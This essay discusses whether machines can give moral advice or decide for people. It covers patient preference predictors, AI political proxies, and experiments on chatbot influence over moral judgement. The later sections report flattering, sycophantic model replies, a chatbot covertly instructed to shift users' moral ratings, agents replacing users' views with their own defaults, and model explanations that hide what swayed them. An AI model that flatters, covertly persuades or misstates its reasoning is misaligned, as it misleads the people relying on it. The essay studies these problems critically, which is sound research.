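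The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A remark about grief can be profound from someone who has lost a child and banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow says the bereaved parent has *moral authority*, which comes from a person's life and the seriousness with which they speak. On this view, a machine lacks moral authority because it has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change, and no face or body to show whether it means what it says. It therefore cannot be wise or foolish, and can at most help people the way a book does.

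Sparrow would deny that the two advisers give the same advice, even though they send the same messages, because only the doctor can stand behind them. The objection has some merit. If Adam learned that a moving message about letting a parent go had come from a machine, he might reasonably feel that it had lost some of its force. People also tend to hear a speaker where there may be none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

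But suppose part of the message pointed out that Adam was thinking about his father's published philosophy, not about how his father had lived. Adam could check this against his own memories, and it would be just as true and useful whoever had sent it. Sparrow accepts that advice on how to frame a problem can come from any source, though he thinks such advice often fails to move people. The point about faces and bodies also seems too strong. People find moral authority in letters by the long dead, whose faces they have never seen, because they know something about the writers' lives.

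The story's effect may come more from Adam's laziness than from the app. He would look just as shallow if he had written to a panel of human ethicists, done what they said and slept soundly. Gogoshin changes the story so that Adam has struggled with the decision and is running out of time. An AI called Hal, which has spent so long with him that it can predict most of his choices, advises him based on his own values and his father's. Adam listens, knowing that the decision is still his and that he'll have to live with it. Few people would criticize this Adam. Gogoshin also doubts that remorse is essential to morality, because a being might notice what matters and be moved by it in some other way.

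The revised story shows that a machine can give useful moral advice, but not that it faces a dilemma of its own. Gogoshin notes that Hal may have no values to measure Adam's against. If Sparrow is right, this lack rules out full moral agency, along with an authority that none of the five senses of emulation covers. It would not stop the machine from reaching the doctor's verdicts or responding to the same considerations. Responsibility for decisions based on such advice is a separate question that belongs with the discussion of who may decide.

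### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on feelings. In the talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" to mean the calculative rationality that computers excel at, in both older rule-based programs and machine learning. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts reckoning with judgement, which the University of Toronto summarizes as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In Smith's view, a system that reckons has nothing at stake. He says computers don't "give a damn", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*).

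Since judgement in this sense is dispassionate, the doctor is set apart by a commitment to getting the decision right, not by sympathy. Having a stake in a decision isn't the same as having this commitment, even if a developer could give a machine a stake by shutting it down after a bad recommendation. A company has a stake in its decisions because it can go bankrupt, but nobody concludes from this that the company itself cares about anything.

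A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, would ask what the doctor's commitment makes the doctor do. Presumably the doctor rechecks a surprising test result, admits mistakes and refuses to sign off on a case without enough information. The machine adviser does all this too, because it gives the same answers as the doctor in every case. Smith can say that the machine does so without caring, but then its lack of commitment makes no difference to any recommendation the ward receives. Like Sparrow's argument, Smith's clearly rules out emulation only in the sense of full moral agency.

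Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls this conception of judgement highly idealized. Pamuk thinks it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that it is less clear what it implies about when and how to use AI. Much official decision-making by people would not meet it. A distracted clerk who adds up patients' points at the end of a long shift is reckoning much as a computer does. Smith's distinction would be of little help to a hospital choosing between this clerk and the machine adviser, since neither is exercising judgement in his sense.

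## Whether an accurate emulation may decide for people

Suppose a surgeon has a system that perfectly predicts what patients would decide, and it predicts that a patient would agree to an operation. If the patient is awake and the surgeon operates without asking, the surgeon wrongs the patient even though the prediction was right, because the patient hasn't consented. Similarly, a pollster who had never been wrong still couldn't declare the winner the night before an election and cancel the vote.

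A hospital could use such a system's output in three ways. A committee writing the rules for allocating kidneys could treat it as *evidence*, weighing the finding that 60 people in 100 would favour Patient A alongside the medical facts. A doctor could treat it as *advice* and remain free to reject it. Or the hospital could treat it as the *decision*, so that A gets the kidney because the system returned "A". Evidence mainly needs to be accurate. Good advice also comes with reasons the doctor can check. Whoever makes the decision needs to be entitled to make it, and accuracy alone does not give a person or a system that right.

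Advice can become a decision without anyone intending it. For example, a doctor who approves 500 recommendations in a row without opening a file is no longer making the decisions.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

The case for acting on predictions is strongest when nobody can ask the person what they want. When adults lose the capacity to make medical decisions, a relative or other surrogate usually decides for them, and in many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard, called substituted judgement, into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (we should do what the patient would have decided). A perfect predictor would answer the factual question, but the moral claim would still need a defence, usually that following patients' earlier values respects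 the autonomy they once had.

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, even among close relatives. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be about 50 per cent accurate.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want.

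Critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from survey data uses the wrong kind of information. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive (written instructions for such a situation), and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most women like S would refuse further tube feeding. Even if S would also refuse, the prediction would rest on other women's values.

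Earp and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient's life, such as emails, blog posts, treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. Developers could give medical material more influence by training on it more times. The family could then ask the model what S would want, how certain she would be, and how involved she would want her relatives to be.

One objection is that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If S's husband accurately reported what she had told him, few people would think it disrespectful to act on his report even if he didn't know her reasons. This reply works well for reports, but the model would usually be inferring S's preferences, and how respectful it is to act on an inference depends on what the inference is based on.

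Marchegiani (2026) presents this as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If S's messages contain relevant evidence, her family should read it directly. They could see when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking, which the model loses in fine-tuning. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns in the general population and still produce a fluent answer in S's style. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, with dates and sources.

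The worry about missing evidence is convincing, and Earp and colleagues themselves warned that a model's confident wording could lead people to rely on it too much. But some evidence is useful only when combined. S may have left 200 remarks about pain, independence and doctors, none of which settles the matter. A search tool would give her exhausted relatives all of them, whereas a predictive model might combine them. A language model may not be the right tool for this, since the small networks that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to individuals' kidney decisions did much better than language models.

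People may also care how others work out their wishes. Someone might accept a prediction based on a questionnaire but object to a hospital reading their old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the predictor or exclude some of their data. That choice matters for authority as well as privacy, because a person who signs up while competent gives the predictor some of the standing of a chosen proxy. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, reports a further suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while they still could. The approved document would be the person's own decision, so nobody would need to ask whether a prediction can replace one.

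### Trials of preference prediction

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first proof of concept for a machine-learning predictor. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, averaging up to 70.6 per cent. According to Earp and colleagues, the developers included two critics of the personalized proposal.

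A program that is 70.6 per cent accurate is still wrong for about three people in ten, on a matter of life and death. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65 in 100 did, a program that always answered "yes" would be 65 per cent accurate.

Unlike the participants, incapacitated patients can't say what they want. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully check a prediction for a real patient. The patient may have left no record and may die without regaining capacity, and a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend testing predictors on competent people and comparing the predictors with human surrogates on the same cases. That seems the best available test, since relatives' guesses are equally hard to check.

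In a smaller study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people each trained an agent based on GPT-4o as their own proxy, then considered resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants and their agents agreed 86.7 per cent of the time. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that the agreement could reflect "simply an agreeable model" or people's tendency to go along with a machine.

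In about 12 per cent of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then changed their mind to agree with it. If the researchers counted those cases as agreement, the agent matched participants' first choices only about 75 per cent of the time. The changes of mind may have been improvements, but an agent that persuades people is doing more than predicting their choices.

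Predictors may also serve some patients worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on records could wrongly predict that a patient without an order wants aggressive treatment, when the patient had avoided discussing death with doctors they didn't trust.

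Relatives are often wrong about what patients want, so it seems reasonable to show them a prediction as evidence, along with its likely error. Letting the prediction determine the decision is harder to justify unless the patient agreed to that in advance. In a survey cited by Earp and colleagues, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want, which weakens the usual argument for leaving the decision to families.

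### Predicting what the public wants

Voters can speak for themselves, so replacing them with a prediction is harder to justify. But consulting them is slow and expensive, and legislatures pass thousands of laws on which most citizens never express a view. César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy" in 2019 as a remedy. A software model of each citizen's views, called a digital twin, would take part in politics on their behalf.

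*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the choices such a twin would have to make. Participants chose between proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, rival candidates for president of Brazil. Fine-tuned models did better than a rule based only on political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, every model predicted this at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

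A twin that is right 80 per cent of the time would cast one vote in five against its owner's wishes. The effect on the result depends on whose votes are wrong. Suppose 60 people in 100 support a policy, and 20 of the 100 twins vote wrongly. If the errors affect a fifth of supporters and a fifth of opponents, the policy gets 56 votes and still passes. If all 20 errors affect supporters, it gets only 40 votes and fails.

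Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish using predictions as a source of knowledge from using them as a procedure. As knowledge, predictions can warn policymakers about likely objections, test their beliefs about what the public will accept and help them justify a proposal. Governments have started doing this. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) gives the example of modelling how "rural voters" might react to climate legislation. If the prediction is wrong, real rural voters can still complain, lobby and vote the government out. If the prediction replaced the vote, they would lose one of the main ways of correcting it.

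Even a perfect forecast of people's judgements wouldn't settle what the policy should be. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that public preferences should help determine policy where there is reasonable philosophical disagreement, but not where many ethical perspectives firmly agree. If a system correctly predicted that most people would deny kidneys to the homeless, a hospital should still not do so.

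### The case for keeping models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, argue that language models should have no part in formal democratic decisions. One of their reasons is that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, as well as for their results. If citizens stop deliberating and voting because a model can predict the outcome, they lose that value even if the prediction is right. Another is that people disagree deeply about values and have unequal power, so they need fair and transparent procedures for reconciling their interests.

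The need for procedures such as voting is clearest for the people who lose. After an election, those who voted for the losing side can check that each vote was counted once, and they can try to win next time. If a model decided instead, they would have to trust a claim about what they and their neighbours would have chosen, without being able to inspect the reasoning behind it. The company that built the model might also have its own interest in the result.

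Lazar and Manuali see a use for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form political groups and hold leaders to account. Revel and Pénigaud favour using AI to find where people might agree, but warn against using it to make binding decisions.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* makes the opposing case. It describes hypothetical AI assistants that would learn people's views and vote on legislation for them, but ask for direct instructions on the issues each person cares about most. Defenders can point out that most people now have no direct say in most laws, and that elected representatives often misjudge what they want. A proxy that citizens can instruct, overrule and dismiss is in some ways more accountable than a legislator they can replace only every few years.

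That argument depends on people controlling their own proxies. It doesn't cover children and animals, though AI Frontiers suggests proxies could represent them too. A young child can't correct a proxy, so whoever builds it largely decides what counts as the child's wishes.

Designers also have to decide what kind of representative a proxy should be. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a delegate, which mirrors the preferences people express, with a trustee, which judges what would serve their interests. A perfect emulation would make an excellent delegate, but a trustee would sometimes have to vote against its owner's stated view. It could then no longer claim authority on the grounds that the owner would have voted the same way.

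### Agents that deliberate for absent people

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) puts the idea into practice on a public website. An agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views and joins discussions while the user is away. To check whether the agents expressed individual views, the researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

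The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the models often seem to have substituted their own default views for the users'. Users can edit anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them. This safeguard helps people who read the email, but the system is meant for people who don't have time to follow every discussion, and they may not read it.

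Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing up a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Having an agent represent them closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

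In separate simulations, agents won budgets closer to what their simulated owners wanted when the owners told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Ballots give articulate and confused voters equal weight, whereas this system would favour people who write good instructions or can get a better model. The designers could fix some of this, for example by limiting message length. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

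### Responsibility and the right to object

Suppose a hospital lets a system allocate kidneys. Patient A gets the kidney and patient B dies. The hospital then discovers that the system had misread B's file. The developer had never heard of B, the doctor didn't make the choice, and the managers can say that the system made fewer mistakes than their staff. Everyone has a partial excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

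The hospital can close this gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the system decides, as it might for a faulty scanner. Blaming the system would be much less satisfactory, because it can't compensate B's family and may be incapable of remorse. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

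Requiring a person to approve each decision is a common proposal, and some participants in the study by Sim and colleagues wanted their AI proxy to work this way. Approval protects the patient only if that person has the time to read the file and the power to refuse; otherwise, it only gives the hospital someone to blame.

B's family also needs reasons they can challenge. If the hospital tells them that A would gain 20 more years of life, B's doctor can dispute the estimate, but if it tells them that 60 per cent of people would choose A, they can dispute little except the survey. A system that perfectly predicted the public's verdicts would therefore still be bad at justifying them. The stated reasons must also be the real ones, but Miles Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what swayed its answer.

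A right to object is of little use unless someone other than the system can change the result, since running the same system again on the same file will probably give the same answer. Donated kidneys don't keep long enough for an appeal, so families may have to challenge the allocation rule beforehand or settle for a correction that helps only later patients.

### Accepting a verdict without understanding it

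Suppose the system's moral verdicts are always correct, and a doctor follows them without understanding the reasons for them. The right patients get kidneys, but the doctor can't explain the decisions to families or handle a similar case when the system is down.

Philosophers call relying on someone else's moral judgement moral deference. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), argues that we usually have good reason to avoid it, because acting well involves understanding why an act is right. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), replies that someone who knows another person's moral judgement is more reliable should sometimes follow it, since refusing puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. Enoch's argument seems right for a doctor deciding who gets a kidney. If the doctor insists on working everything out alone and makes more mistakes,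 patients suffer from them. The argument is less persuasive when people are deciding how to live their own lives, because working out what they value is part of what they want to do.

A doctor can check a laboratory's record against what later happens to patients, but has no equally independent way to check an AI system's record on moral questions. To find out whether the system's verdicts are right, the doctor has to use the moral judgement that the system was supposed to replace, or rely on somebody else's.

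Emulation seems to avoid this problem, because researchers can check whether a system predicts what a particular person will conclude. Suppose it could tell you today what you would decide about your mother's care after a month of thought. Following that prediction would give you your own verdict without the understanding you would have gained during the month. You might also be less able to live with the decision. And if the choice is hard in Chang's sense, your reasons won't determine an answer until you commit yourself, even if somebody can predict what you'll choose.

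### What people say they want

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. People disliked having machines make these decisions even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. Limiting machines to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to make them acceptable, but the aversion was hard to remove.

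Later research mostly supports this. *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* found that people want to know when an organization has used AI, to get an explanation, and to have a human make the final decision. These preferences were slightly weaker, but still present, among younger and better-informed people. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people also expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian, and trust them less when they are.

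People may be more willing to let AI decide for them in politics than elsewhere. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Will AI replace policymakers* describes a 2020 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm, though this may reflect dissatisfaction with parliament more than trust in algorithms.

AI companies also disagree publicly about whether AI should decide for people. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI defended keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd"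 to suggest he favoured surrendering free will.

People can become less resistant to an AI's ethical advice once they have seen it. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes Wharton School research that compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the *New York Times* ethicist. In a blind comparison, members of the public preferred the AI's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6 per cent preferred a human adviser before seeing the advice. The figure was 53.2 per cent among people who had seen it, and 46.3 per cent when the researchers hid who had written it.

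The drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent is large. The further drop is small, and chance could explain it if the three groups were about the same size. However, other studies have also found that people agree less with answers they think came from an AI. Appiah suggested to the researchers that ChatGPT had succeeded by being persuasive and finding a "cultural average". If so, people may have liked the advice because it was close to what they already thought.

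The experiment was also about advice, which people can ignore. Someone might prefer ChatGPT's advice on whether to continue a parent's treatment and still be horrified if the hospital followed it without asking them.

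## How machine advice changes a person's moral judgement

In experiments, many people follow a machine's moral advice. They do so even though they tend to trust it less than a person's advice, as the University of Kent reports from four studies with over 2,600 participants. Researchers need some care to show that advice changed someone's judgement, and much more to show that it improved it.

### Four ways to measure influence

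To test whether a chatbot can change people's minds about the two kidney patients, researchers could divide volunteers at random into two groups, show one group advice to choose A and the other advice to choose B, and ask everyone for a verdict. Since only chance decides who sees which advice, a large difference between the groups must come from the advice. But this design doesn't show what people would have chosen without advice. If 70 per cent choose A in the group advised to choose A and 30 per cent do in the other, both pieces of advice may have worked, or perhaps 70 per cent would have chosen A anyway and only the advice to choose B had any effect. A third group that got no advice would show which explanation is right.

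The researchers could instead ask each person to rate the cases before and after talking with the chatbot, which shows whose ratings changed and by how much. However, people may stick to their first rating to seem consistent, or change it because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see. Some ratings would also change without the advice, so the researchers need a comparison group that rates the same cases twice without receiving it.

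A follow-up weeks later can show whether a change in judgement lasts or was only a reaction to arguments still fresh in the mind. The comparison ratings have to cover the same period, and the results may mislead if the people who drop out differ from those who return.

Finally, researchers can ask people what they would have judged without the advice. The answers show how aware people are of the advice's influence, but they are poor evidence of what people would have judged, because people may not know. If people could correctly discount the influence, two groups randomly assigned different advice would give the same hypothetical answers on average.

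### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used random assignment to study hypothetical judgements. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied only the wording, but ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them, along with a trolley problem to judge, either the bystander at the switch or the stranger on the bridge. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

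The advice changed people's judgements in both versions. Most people normally reject pushing the stranger. The team's follow-up paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that 63 per cent approved of it after ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent after it argued against. When the same advice was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

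These figures may overstate the effect on a typical reader. The analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers registered this rule in advance, and it makes sense for their purposes, but people who remember advice are probably more likely to follow it.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had seen, which suggests that they underestimated its influence. If the right 20 per cent had admitted to being swayed, that difference would have disappeared. The 80 per cent figure alone is weaker evidence, because the 20 per cent who said they would have judged differently could be enough to explain the advice's effect. If 44 per cent would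 have approved of pushing the stranger without advice, each of ChatGPT's two kinds of answer need only have changed the minds of 19 people in 100. Only 67 per cent of participants thought that the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

By the time of the follow-up paper, ChatGPT reliably recognized the trolley problem and no longer recommended either option. The earlier experiment still shows how people respond to confident advice that could just as easily have been the opposite.

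### Advice without reasons

Readers often rate language models' moral arguments highly. In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues tested whether people are persuaded by these arguments, using the bridge case and two of the old ChatGPT answers. They showed some people the full answer and others only the sentence with the recommendation. The study, published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*, analysed responses from 1,269 people who passed the same kind of memory check.

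| Named source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to do so | Approved of pushing after advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while the argument had no significant effect. With about 150 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one nearly as large as the recommendation's.

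Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 out of 6, compared with 3.29 without one), but they were no more likely to follow it. One reason may be that the argument told them little they didn't already know. Anyone who reads the bridge case can see that pushing one person would save five, and knows that pushing someone off a bridge is normally murder. An argument might matter more if it contained something the reader hadn't thought of, such as a medical fact about one of the kidney patients.

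Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy escape from a distressing dilemma, and then find reasons to justify having followed it. They point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible than people who followed the same advice from a moral adviser, as if to make up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. But this compares only people who followed the advice, and the two groups may have had different reasons for doing so. People might follow a moral adviser out of respect but, having no such respect for ChatGPT, follow its advice only if it already seemed plausible. The ratings would then differ even if nobody had justified anything afterwards.

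The experiment also didn't test the escape explanation directly, since everyone got advice whether they wanted it or not. Researchers could test this by letting people choose whether to see advice, then checking whether those most distressed by the dilemma are the most likely to ask for it and follow it. The published version is more cautious about the explanation, saying that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

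Other studies give the escape explanation mixed support. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. As the explanation predicts, people who worried more about making mistakes were more likely to follow advice from either ChatGPT or an expert, and their trust in AI was unrelated to this. However, decisions based on negative emotions were among the hardest to influence, although one might expect people to be especially keen to escape those. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff proposes that people adopt advice to save effort, which is a different motive from escaping distress and would also apply to decisions nobody finds painful.

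### Interpretive dance and sentient laptops

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas that people are more likely to face than the trolley problem. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants in Britain answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. As in the trolley studies, whether the advice was attributed to GPT-4o or to a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

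In a second experiment, 490 people answered a moral dilemma before and after talking to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o under another name. The researchers had instructed it to be helpful to some participants and useless to others. The useless version told someone who asked about lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version as far worse. But when AdviceAI then gave sensible-looking advice about the dilemma, people who had just received useless advice from it changed their answers about as much as those who had received good advice.

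In the third experiment, with 663 participants, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option but varied its reasons. Some people got good reasons, and others got only a neutral summary of the dilemma. The rest got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and resent a low price and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale. People who got only the summary moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for those who got good reasons, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. People who got absurd reasons moved about 7 points towards altruism.

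Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the advice as long as it seems good enough, and do not weigh the reasons for themselves. The evidence for deference is fairly strong, but the summary in the "no reasons" version repeated that the laptop could sell for $300, which is the main reason to break the promise. So some participants may have been thinking about the extra $100 rather than deferring to the machine.

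### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

People in these studies made all their judgements within minutes of the advice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the influence lasts. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

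If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot was instructed to lower it by citing mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot stressed harms and duties to raise it. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose at random whether to push it up or down.

| Condition | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
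| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

*Regression to the mean* could produce what look like lasting changes here without any persuasion. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone who rates an act 8 may be feeling unusually severe that day and will, on average, rate it slightly lower next time. Ratings of 2 tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings in the direction they already tended to move. The average rating held steady after the neutral conversations, but this doesn't show that individual ratings did, because those conversations followed both high and low ratings, and the falls and rises would largely cancel out.

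The paper's main measure, a "persuasion index", has the same problem. It divides each change by the first rating. When the chatbot was persuading, any movement in the intended direction counts as positive, but after a neutral conversation only a rise does. Suppose one rating falls from 8 to 7 and another rises from 2 to 3. If the chatbot was arguing for both changes, they score 0.125 and 0.5, an average of 0.31. In the neutral condition, the same changes score −0.125 and 0.5, an average of 0.19.

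Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement by comparing high ratings with high and low with low. Both kinds of rating moved significantly during five minutes of persuasion, but not during five minutes of neutral chat. The chatbot therefore seems to have had an immediate effect. Part of that effect may have come from discussing the act at all, since five minutes of thought might soften an extreme view even if nobody argues against it.

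The supplement gives much weaker evidence that the effect lasted. The researchers compared people's ratings just after the conversation with their ratings two weeks later. High ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, which the researchers recognize as regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but it also means that the gap between the conditions narrowed. For example, if two ratings start at 7.5 and the chatbot lowers only one of them, to 7.0, that rating could be 6.8 two weeks later and the other 6.9. This would fit the researchers' result, even though the conversation had left almost no lasting difference. They needed to compare the first ratings with the final ones in matched groups, but they do not report that comparison.

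They also say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but their own statistics don't support this. The claim relies on Cohen's *d*, which for this kind of comparison is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It can be checked by dividing the reported *t* statistic by the square root of the number of people:

- immediately after the conversation, 3.514 / √51 = 0.49, where the paper gives 0.181;
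- two weeks later, 2.081 / √45 = 0.31, where the paper gives 0.413.

By this calculation the effect shrank, whereas the paper's figures more than double. Most of the paper's values for *d* match the standard deviation of the differences, so the researchers may have reported that standard deviation instead of dividing by it. If so, the correct values for the push towards strictness are about 0.79 at first and 0.65 two weeks later, and those for the push towards leniency are about 0.61 and 0.64. These effects are still sizeable, but neither grew much, and the later values may also reflect regression to the mean.

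Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion. Asking them directly would have been a better test, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it has an agenda. A future study could also avoid most of the problem with regression to the mean by randomly choosing, for each act, whether the chatbot argues for leniency or strictness, regardless of the participant's first rating.

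### Flattery and apologies

A chatbot can affect people's moral judgement by making them surer of what they already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in personal quarrels. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided they were. On average, the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

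The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to do one or the other. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

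In the imagined quarrels, people who got the flattering reply felt more in the right by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In real conflicts, the effects were smaller but still clear, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the messages they wrote to the other person after a critical reply, and in 50 per cent of those they wrote after a flattering one.

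Neither telling people that the reply came from an AI nor making its tone warmer or more mechanical significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to ask for advice again. Stanford University (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery because models phrase it so neutrally. For example, one man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

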